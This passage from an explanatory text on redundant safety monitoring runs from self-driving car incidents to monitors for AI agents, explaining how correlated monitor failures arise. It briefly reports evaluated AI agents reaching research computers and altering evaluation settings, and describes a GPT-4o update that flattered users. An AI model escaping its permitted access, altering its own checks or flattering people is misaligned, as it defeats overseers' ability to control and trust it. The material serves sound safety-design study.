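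A checker can also be too cautious. If the designer assumes the floor is always wet, the robot will stop for obstacles it could easily have avoided, and the staff may ask someone to loosen the limit.

### A second computer that can stop the vehicle

A checker that runs on the main computer stops working when that computer does. This may be acceptable for a warehouse robot whose brakes close when they lose power. A car on a freeway still needs steering while it slows down, so it has to be fail-operational, meaning it can keep performing a function after a fault, at least long enough to reach a safe state.

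A typical arrangement has a second computer with its own sensors and battery, and its own connections to the brakes and steering:

1. While the main computer drives, it regularly sends the second computer a path to a safe stop, based on the current traffic.
2. The second computer listens for a heartbeat from the main one and uses its own sensors to check that the latest path is still clear.
3. If the heartbeat stops, or the main computer reports a fault, the second computer takes control of the brakes and steering.
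4. It follows the latest path and brakes harder if its own sensors detect an obstacle.
5. It turns on the hazard lights and keeps the car stopped until a person has inspected the fault.

A car travelling at 65 mph, or about 29 m/s, takes nearly 10 seconds and about 140 metres to stop if it brakes gently at 3 m/s². The second battery has to power the sensors, computer, steering and brakes for at least that long, and for longer if the car needs to change lanes to reach the shoulder.

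The designer also has to decide which command the car follows when its two computers disagree. If the main computer commands gentle braking and the second commands hard braking, following the harder command protects against a missed obstacle, but a false detection by the second computer could then cause a rear-end crash. This is the same choice as between voting rules for the tank, but it is harder here because the car may be moving fast when the commands conflict.

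### Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. Volvo had built the car with a second system that could brake, which included forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's automated system drove.

The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

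| Seconds before impact | What the automated system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It changed the class to "other" and planned to steer around her |
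| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel, with the car at 39 mph |

The sensors worked, but the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road.

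At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. Within Uber's limits on braking, it could have stopped in about 42 metres, so a correct prediction then would have let it stop in time. At 1.2 seconds, it had about 22 metres left. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, plus the distance travelled during any delay in the brakes. A collision might still have happened, but at a much lower speed. By the end of the one-second pause, less than 4 metres remained.

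Uber had introduced the pause because it worried about false alarms making the car brake violently for no reason. Removing the pause alone would not have produced full braking, because the software was also designed not to brake hard when its permitted braking could not prevent the crash. The design relied on the operator to handle emergencies but did not alert her when the pause began. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars.

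Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided a collision in 17 of them, mainly because a slower car would have given her time to walk clear. In the other three, it would have cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. These favourable results come from the system's maker and assume ideal sensors. The car was travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the system's stated speed range for pedestrians.

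Uber had technical reasons for switching off Volvo's warning and braking system. The system's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so each could have misread the other's signals, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems. The two channels could therefore interfere with each other even though they had separate sensors. The NTSB found that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing its functions had removed a layer of redundancy. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking available during automated driving. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors.

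### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

The system's constantly changing classification in Tempe was a sign that it did not recognise what was in front of the car. A monitor could have counted the changes and slowed the car after the second or third. Designers of automated vehicles try to identify unfamiliar inputs with what are often called out-of-distribution detectors.

A driving network trained to sort images into known classes will assign one of those classes to almost anything, including an object absent from its training. A detector scores how unusual each input is. One method bases the score on the network's confidence in its answer. Another measures how far the network's internal representation of the image lies from those of its training images. A third runs several separately trained networks and measures how much their answers differ. The first two methods rely on the driving network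 itself, so they can fail on the same inputs it does. The third is less prone to this, but networks trained on the same images may still give the same wrong answer.

The designer then sets a threshold. Lowering it catches more unfamiliar inputs but causes more false alarms. Researchers often report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar images in a test set. Even a low rate can make a detector useless on the road. If a detector checks 10 familiar images a second and raises a false alarm on 1% of them, it produces 360 false alarms an hour.

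If errors were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would cut false alarms to about one every 28 hours. But consecutive images are almost identical, so an odd shadow that fools the detector once will probably fool it again a tenth of a second later. The true rate is somewhere between that figure and the rate without the three-alarm rule, and measuring it requires driving tests. The designer should therefore ask for false alarms per hour and missed events, as well as errors per image.

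Miss rates are harder to trust than false-alarm rates because a developer can measure false alarms over thousands of hours of ordinary driving, but can measure misses only with unfamiliar objects that somebody thought to include in a test. Waymo's cars have had both kinds of problem in service, with too many requests for help in one set of events and too few warnings in another.

### The San Francisco blackout

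On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also reported that a spike in requests created a backlog, which in some cases delayed the answers and added to congestion.

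Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities commission that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It said the cars handled the dark signals without notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests rose well above their usual level. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some had ordinary causes such as congestion. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the remaining cases.

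The requests overloaded the remote workers, whom all the cars shared. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that about 70 were on duty at any one time for the whole fleet. That may be enough when cars need help at different times. If 800 cars sent a request at once and each took a worker 30 seconds, the last car would wait nearly six minutes. A blackout makes requests arrive together, so the average number of requests on a normal day is a poor guide to how many workers the company needs.

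*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 31 calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline for first responders, one of which lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday, and thought its records missed many more.

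It is less clear how much lost communication contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and CBS News says that the cars lost contact with their base. In its filing, Waymo attributes the slow answers to the number of requests and does not mention a lost connection, though it says that power cuts at its own facilities had led it to start recalling cars at about 3 p.m. The cause affects the remedy, because more remote workers would not help a car that cannot reach them.

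Experts also disagreed about the remedy. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and that regulators had created the problem by requiring one. In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman saw a failure of operational management and no apparent fault in the cars' software. Backup workers would help with an overload, but a car that can pull over by itself is also protected when the whole network fails.

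Stopping was also a poor safe state in this case, because many cars waiting at intersections at once can block the streets that emergency vehicles need, whereas a single car is only a nuisance. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the operator treats each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need less confirmation. The alert draws on requests from the whole fleet. Waymo could also use the power company's outage reports to decide which areas to mark, which would give it a source of information outside the cars.

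### Freeway construction zones

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

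The two explanations call for different repairs. If the software failed to recognise the zone, the signal was missing, and a separate source such as closure notices would help. If it recognised the zone but gave more weight to another hazard, a second copy of the signal might be outweighed too. A simple checker could enforce a firm rule against entering a marked closure, though it would need an exception for when staying in the lane would cause a crash.

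Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. It improved their recognition of construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also added operational measures to keep cars out of planned closures and gave remote workers more ability to help. Cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

Despite the repairs, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo said that the construction zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company paused driverless freeway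 rides in its other markets too. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department as describing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department's statement did not explain why the cars had entered the closure.

These figures don't give a miss rate, because they leave out the construction zones the cars handled correctly. But seven cars made the same kind of error on one day in May, and three did so at one closure in November. All the cars in a fleet run similar software, so they can fail together, like identical sensors on a tank. If the company detects the first car's mistake quickly, it could close that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet before other cars repeat it.

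The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the ban will stay until Waymo demonstrates safe driving around construction zones and emergency vehicles.

### What the vehicle rules require

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, is voluntary but widely used by manufacturers. It grades hazards from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could control it. For the highest grade, D, a designer can divide the requirement between two channels that each meet a lower grade, but only after showing that they are sufficiently independent. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from equipment that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that cannot see through fog. Uber's system in Tempe likewise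 reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

UN Regulation 157 is binding in countries that apply it and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver remains available to take over. The system has to recognise when its operating conditions are about to end and ask the driver to take control. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The system also has to detect weather that shortens its sensors' range and respond, for example by slowing down or handing over. A single error in perception should not create a hazard, even if no component has failed. The regulation lets manufacturers show how their designs achieve this, so it doesn't prescribe a separate visibility sensor.

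Robotaxis without a driver need different rules. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The regulation requires a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185 and notes late changes to the requirements for fallback, the response when normal automated driving cannot continue. The site's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers operational design domains and how a system should perform in critical situations and after failures. In the safety case, the manufacturer has to defend its choice of shared or separate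 signals, and the assessor can ask for the traces and failure rates described above.

The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026, because countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation. The forum also adopted a parallel technical regulation for countries that use a different UN agreement, including the United States. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that this parallel regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking. When Waymo's cars entered the closure near Burlingame, a rule from the state agency that issues their permits took them off the freeway.

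## Detecting unsafe operation of AI models and agents

A language model, the AI that writes text in chatbots, can also end up in conditions its developer didn't test. So can an agent, which is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by booking a delivery or changing a file. Neither has a physical quantity to measure, such as a fuel level, so the designer first has to decide what counts as unsafe operation.

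### Six unsafe conditions

Suppose the fuel depot uses an AI agent to schedule deliveries. The agent reads the tank levels and the customers' orders, then books time on the pipeline. The tank keeps its own alarm and trip.

| Unsafe condition | Example at the depot | Possible signal |
|---|---|---|
| Input unlike the training data | An order for a fuel blend that did not exist when the developer trained the model | A score of how unusual the order is |
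| Stale or corrupted data | Tank levels that stopped updating three hours ago | The age of the latest reading |
| Faulty serving software, which runs the model and delivers its answers | An update that garbles a few answers in every thousand | Wrong answers to test questions sent to the live system |
| Missing logs | Bookings with no record of why the agent made them | Gaps in the numbering of log entries |
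| A stopped monitor | The program that checks each booking has crashed | A missing heartbeat |
| Harmful behaviour | A booking that would overfill a tank, or a false report to staff | An action outside fixed limits, or a reviewer's objection |

Missing logs and stopped monitors are latent failures, since the agent keeps booking deliveries as usual. Harmful behaviour is the hardest to detect, because a false report can look like a true one to anyone who doesn't check the tank.

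Ordinary software faults deserve as much attention as the model itself. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analyses 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models. It traces the main reliability problems to the surrounding software, its configuration and its deployment rather than to flaws in the models. Many of these users run models on their own equipment, so a large company's servers may fail differently. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists 15 hidden failure modes in deployed systems, including version drift, in which a system's behaviour changes between model versions. At the depot, an agent that handled every order correctly in March could misread some in April although nobody at the site had changed anything.

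### Five channels and what they share

The easiest channel to add is the model's own report. The agent can state how sure it is about a booking, or flag an order it cannot interpret. But whatever made it misread an order can also make it confident in that misreading, and the same problem arises when a camera is used to check its own view.

A second model can review each booking and approve or block it. It can judge things that no simple rule covers, such as whether an email to a customer is misleading. Fixed rules cover less but are more predictable. For example, the depot could block any booking larger than the free space in the tank. Such a rule is a form of run-time assurance.

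Platform telemetry is data that servers record about their own operation, such as response times, error counts and the age of each tank reading. It shows a stale feed at once but cannot show whether a booking makes sense. Users know the site and can report what looks wrong, but their reports arrive late and cover only what they can see.

The designer can trace these channels just as they would trace the wiring of two float switches. In the table below, the base model is the trained model that a developer adapts into a product. The context is the text the model works from, including its instructions and any messages or documents. The host is the computer the model runs on, and the credentials are the accounts and keys that give the model access to other systems.

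| Shared with the agent | Model's own report | Second model | Fixed rules | Platform telemetry | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes | If it comes from the same family | No | No | No |
| Training data | Yes | Probably much of it | No | No | No |
| Context | Yes | If it reads the same messages | Rarely | No | Partly |
| Data feeds | Yes | Often | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes |
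| Host | Yes | Often | Often | Often | Only the reporting form |
| Credentials | Yes | If both use one account | If both use one account | If both use one account | No |

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) gives a longer list for AI reviewers that vote on changes to computer systems, adding the tools the reviewers use, the sources they search and the company that hosts them. He and Yu say that varying any of these may reduce shared errors, but the designer still has to measure whether it does.

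A backup model can fail in the same cases as the primary model if they share a base model. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a small Llama model that sometimes invented software package names and had a larger Llama model as its fallback. The larger model also failed in 71 of the 85 cases that the small model could not resolve, often inventing the same names. The experiment did not include a fallback from another model family, so it cannot show how many of the 71 cases were hard for any model.

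Fixed rules don't depend on the agent's training, but they may use the same data. A stuck tank gauge would give the wrong level to both the agent and the rule that checks the tank's free space, so the rule needs a second source, such as a separate level sensor or the pipeline's flow meter.

A monitor's host and credentials are easy to overlook because they don't affect what it concludes. If the monitor runs on the agent's server, one crash can stop both. If the agent's account can edit the logs or the alarm limits, a mistaken command can both cause harm and erase the evidence. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating gained access to the company's research computers and changed evaluation settings, so monitoring records and settings need to be kept where an agent can't change them. At the depot, the monitor could run under a separate account, with logs that the agent can add to but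 not change.

### Programs written separately from one specification

Few studies have directly measured how often AI monitors fail together. Much of the evidence comes from ordinary software, where researchers have studied whether separately written programs make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer.

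*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

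Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. Based on the statistics that Knight and Leveson report, this would have happened on only about 126 tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. The shared faults that the researchers analysed all appeared at both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them.

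Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing their result. They had studied one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience outside their degrees. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later found that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce the faults behind these joint failures.

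### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the original experiment forty years later, with AI coding agents in place of the students. It kept the specification, the 200 entry tests and the million further tests. Five agents, running 23 different models, wrote programs in three languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry tests.

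| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the entry tests | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 126 | About 115 |

The most common mistake again involved geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs by several agents.

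Using a different agent gave little protection against shared failures. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same tests. This happened in 65% of pairs written by the same agent and 55% of pairs written by different agents.

Ron and colleagues took the majority answer in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. More than half of the 387 comes from one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so a designer who had already discarded the worst program would gain much less from voting.

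About two-thirds of the groups never failed. The remaining 5,452 averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419. An average so close to the maximum suggests that the same mistake made the vote fail in nearly all of them. Voting removed errors that only one program made but not errors that two or more shared. Shared failures, measured by the beta factor, limit a pair of identical sensors in the same way.

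A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion after testing programs by 12 models on 224 problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all three. Average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91 when five programs voted. Mixing models helped far more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

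### Language models that give the same wrong answer

A monitor that reads an agent's messages is closer to a model answering questions than to a radar program. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models on multiple-choice tests and a task rating job applicants. On one test with four options per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%.

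Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. A designer who picks the two best models available may therefore get two that make similar errors. Choosing models from different companies does not reliably prevent this either. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

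Some models also graded others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was often stronger for models from the grader's own company. A depot that has a related model grade its agent's bookings would overestimate the agent's accuracy for the same reason.

Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the correct answer was often outvoted.

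Comparing how models write can help identify models with different weaknesses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a file-compression program to compare the answers of 38 models in pairs. Two texts compress better together when they have more patterns in common. On separate tests, the pairs of models with the least in common agreed on wrong answers beyond chance about half as much as the pairs with the most. The relationship was weak for individual pairs, with a rank correlation of about −0.2, so this method could help a designer shortlist pairs but could not replace testing the chosen pair.

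### Two monitors that each miss 10%

The designer of a pair of monitors needs to know how often both would be wrong at once and miss the same danger, which none of these percentages shows directly. The 60% that Kim and colleagues found, for instance, is the chance that two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that each monitor misses a dangerous booking, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both monitors always miss the same cases. The definition of correlation gives:

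P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If both have the same miss probability p, this becomes:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous bookings and their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. A correlation of 0.5 between their misses adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.5 percentage points, for a total of 5.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Both monitors miss | Chance that the second misses when the first has |
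|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for language models on some tasks. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured average correlations between models' errors of 0.53 on maths problems, 0.27 on programming and 0.25 on science questions. These values can't be assumed to hold in a safety calculation for monitors, because detecting dangerous bookings is a different task, but they make it hard to defend assuming zero correlation.

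Buying the second monitor from another company may change little. In a smaller comparison of 15 models on general questions, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. If each monitor misses 10% of dangerous bookings, that difference would lower the share missed by both only from about 5.8% to 5.1%. Replacing the second monitor with a fixed rule that misses half of all dangerous bookings would do about as well (0.1 × 0.5 = 5%) if the rule's misses were independent of the first monitor's.

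Correlation has the opposite effect on false alarms, reducing the total. Suppose each monitor wrongly blocks 5% of good bookings, and either one can block a booking alone. Independent monitors would block 9.75% of good bookings, while a correlation of 0.5 between their false alarms would reduce that to about 7.4%. A pair that causes few extra false alarms may therefore look efficient when the second monitor mostly repeats the first.

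The designer can measure how often both monitors miss the same danger by testing them on the same set of dangerous examples. This can take hundreds of examples. If the true joint miss rate were 1%, a set of 300 would still produce no joint misses about 5% of the time, so that result is only just enough to support a claim that the rate is below 1%. The examples also have to resemble the dangers the site will face, because monitors that miss different easy cases can still miss the same hard ones.

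### Three or more monitors

With more than two monitors, pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate how often they all fail at once. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous bookings, and the misses of every pair have a correlation of 0.5. The chance that all three miss the same dangerous booking could be anywhere from 1% to 5.5%.

In one plausible case, no monitor can judge about 5.3% of dangerous bookings, so every monitor misses them, and each independently misses 5% of the rest. The miss rates and pairwise correlations are the same as above. Two monitors both miss about 5.5% of dangerous bookings, and three all miss about 5.3%. Adding a third monitor, or even a tenth, therefore barely reduces the share missed.

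Chen found signs of this in a study of 67 models from 21 companies and other developers. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), whereas a calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the 95% confidence interval is wide (3.0% to 8.1%), but even its lower end is above the prediction. The gap between the observed and predicted rates was close to zero for two models and grew as more were added.

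Multiple-choice tests can understate how often all models fail together, because at least one model in a large group will probably guess correctly. In multiple-choice form, there was no measurable share of the science questions that every model got wrong. When Chen removed the options from 79 of them and asked for written answers, every model got the same 10 wrong. A depot that wants to know how often its monitors all miss a danger should therefore test them in the answer format they will use at work.

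### Votes based on the same evidence

Even models with nothing in common can fail together if they read the same false data. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, consider five AI reviewers, any three of which can approve a change. If three of them rely on the same outdated record, that record alone can lead them to approve a bad change.

Adding reviewers doesn't solve this if a change still needs only three approvals, because the three that share the record can still approve it, however many others object. The designer has to give some of those three a different source or change the voting rule. He and Yu recommend counting separate paths of evidence rather than agents. Their results come from mathematical proofs and simulations with assumed faults, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

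The principle can favour a cheaper design. Two copies of one model, one reading the tank gauge and the other the flow meter, may catch a stuck gauge that three different models would miss if they all read that gauge. The two copies would still share the model's weaknesses, so the best choice depends on whether bad data or errors by the model are the greater risk at the site.

In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) compared approval rules using 12 small models that checked payments. At equal safety, a rule requiring approvals based on at least two separate records blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%.

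Discussion can spread an error to agents that started with good evidence. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), each agent in a group saw part of the evidence, and the group discussed it before voting. When the discussion included false testimony, the share of votes for the true answer was 50.6 percentage points lower than in honest groups. The size of this effect did not clearly differ between models.

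Discussion can also make separate opinions converge. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compares three agents' first answers with their answers after a debate. Debate was only slightly more accurate than a simple vote on the first answers, and it increased the share of questions on which all three agreed on a wrong answer. Gradient Institute, a research organisation, points out that an oversight system may mistake such agreement for a sign of reliability when it comes from a shared weakness. The depot should at least record each monitor's verdict before the monitors see one another's, because a disagreement at that stage may be the only warning.

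### Anthropic's serving faults

Two company accounts from 2025 show how such channels work in practice. The first, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), describes three overlapping faults that made some answers from its Claude models worse in August and September. The software that served the models had changed, but the models had not.

| Fault | Began | Effect | First correction |
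|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Worse answers, at first to 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Stray characters, such as Thai in an English answer, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A hidden fault in a compiler, which translates programs for the chips | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 September |

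The first fault grew on 29 August, when engineers made a routine change to how the system shares work between servers and accidentally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so the fault affected some users much more than others.

The third fault had existed for months, but a workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a related problem had also hidden this one. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. The Deepwater Horizon control pod had a similar pair of faults, in which one defect may have cancelled another.

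Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A fault that affects few requests is also hard to distinguish from chance variation. If a model normally answers 900 of a test's 1,000 questions correctly, its score can easily vary by 10 questions either way by chance. A fault in 0.8% of requests would affect about 8 questions and make only some of those answers wrong.

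User reports were the channel that worked, but they were slow. Complaints began in early August and at first looked like the usual variation. The company opened an investigation in late August, after complaints became more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's change. Privacy rules protected users by limiting which conversations engineers could read, but this made the faults harder to reproduce.

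Comparing platforms might have helped. Amazon and Google also offer Claude through their own services. The first fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the second affected neither. If an automatic check had sent the same questions to these two services and Anthropic's own every hour, a growing difference between the answers would have suggested that the fault was in the servers rather than the model, although detecting the early stage would have required many questions.

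Anthropic said it would continuously run quality tests on the systems that serve users, so the tests are end-to-end. It also added a check for unexpected characters. This check is a fixed rule that doesn't need a second model, and it would catch a fault like the Thai characters before most users saw it.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In the second case, one channel did give a warning before launch, but the company went ahead despite it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

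Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's general behaviour:

- Standard tests, which generally gave good results but included none for flattery.
- A trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version.
- Expert testers, some of whom thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The experts had not named flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. OpenAI launched the update because of the favourable results, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

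The user trial was less independent of the training than it looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI also used such ratings among its measures for judging user trials. A model that learned to please raters would therefore become more flattering and also do well in the trial. Similarly, a high-level alarm that relies on the tank's gauge can fail when the gauge does.

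User feedback helped reveal Claude's stray characters and faulty code because these got in people's way. It was misleading about flattery, which is pleasant, so many users had no reason to report it. A site that relies on user reports should use another channel for failures that its users would not notice or would not object to. At the depot, customers would soon complain about a late delivery, but probably not about one that arrived early because the agent had skipped a safety check.

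OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and would block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. In effect, it changed the voting rule so that a single channel can stop a release, though this will also delay some good updates.

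## Whether AI warning signals should be required to have redundant channels

After their 2025 faults, Anthropic and OpenAI each decided which checks to add. Other developers can decide differently, and the people who rely on their systems have no say. A legal requirement would take that decision away from developers, as aviation and nuclear regulators already do for some signals. Whether it would make AI systems safer depends on what it required.

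### The case for a requirement

Once people have a warning, they rely on it. Supervisors at Buncefield often let a tank fill until an alarm sounded, so a failed alarm left them worse off than if they had known the tank had no alarm. Similarly, an engineer who knows that a monitor reviews every command from a coding agent will read fewer of those commands, since the monitor is meant to save that work.

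Users also have no reason to complain when the program that watches for harmful actions stops, because the service looks the same as before. If a chatbot answers slowly, users notice and some leave, so the company has a commercial reason to fix it. Customers can't compare products by warning channels they can't see, so a company that pays for a second channel gets little credit until somebody needs it.

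The FAA did not raise its standard for takeoff warnings until six years after the fatal Detroit crash, and older aircraft such as the one that crashed at Madrid kept their single-channel warnings. This history is a good argument for setting a standard early but a weaker one for redundant channels, which the FAA did not require.

### The case against

A second AI reviewer roughly doubles the cost of monitoring because it has to read everything the first one reads. If either reviewer can block an action, the second one also adds false alarms, and staff may start approving blocked actions without reading them.

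Extra channels need extra logic to choose between them, and that logic can fail. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 on which two of the four engines stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. The aircraft had two fuel computers and used the one that seemed healthier, but a fault kept that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. An independent device measured the fuel levels and could warn of low fuel. The computer that controlled the cockpit warnings was designed to ignore this device unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms, so its warning never reached the crew. They landed safely at Amsterdam.

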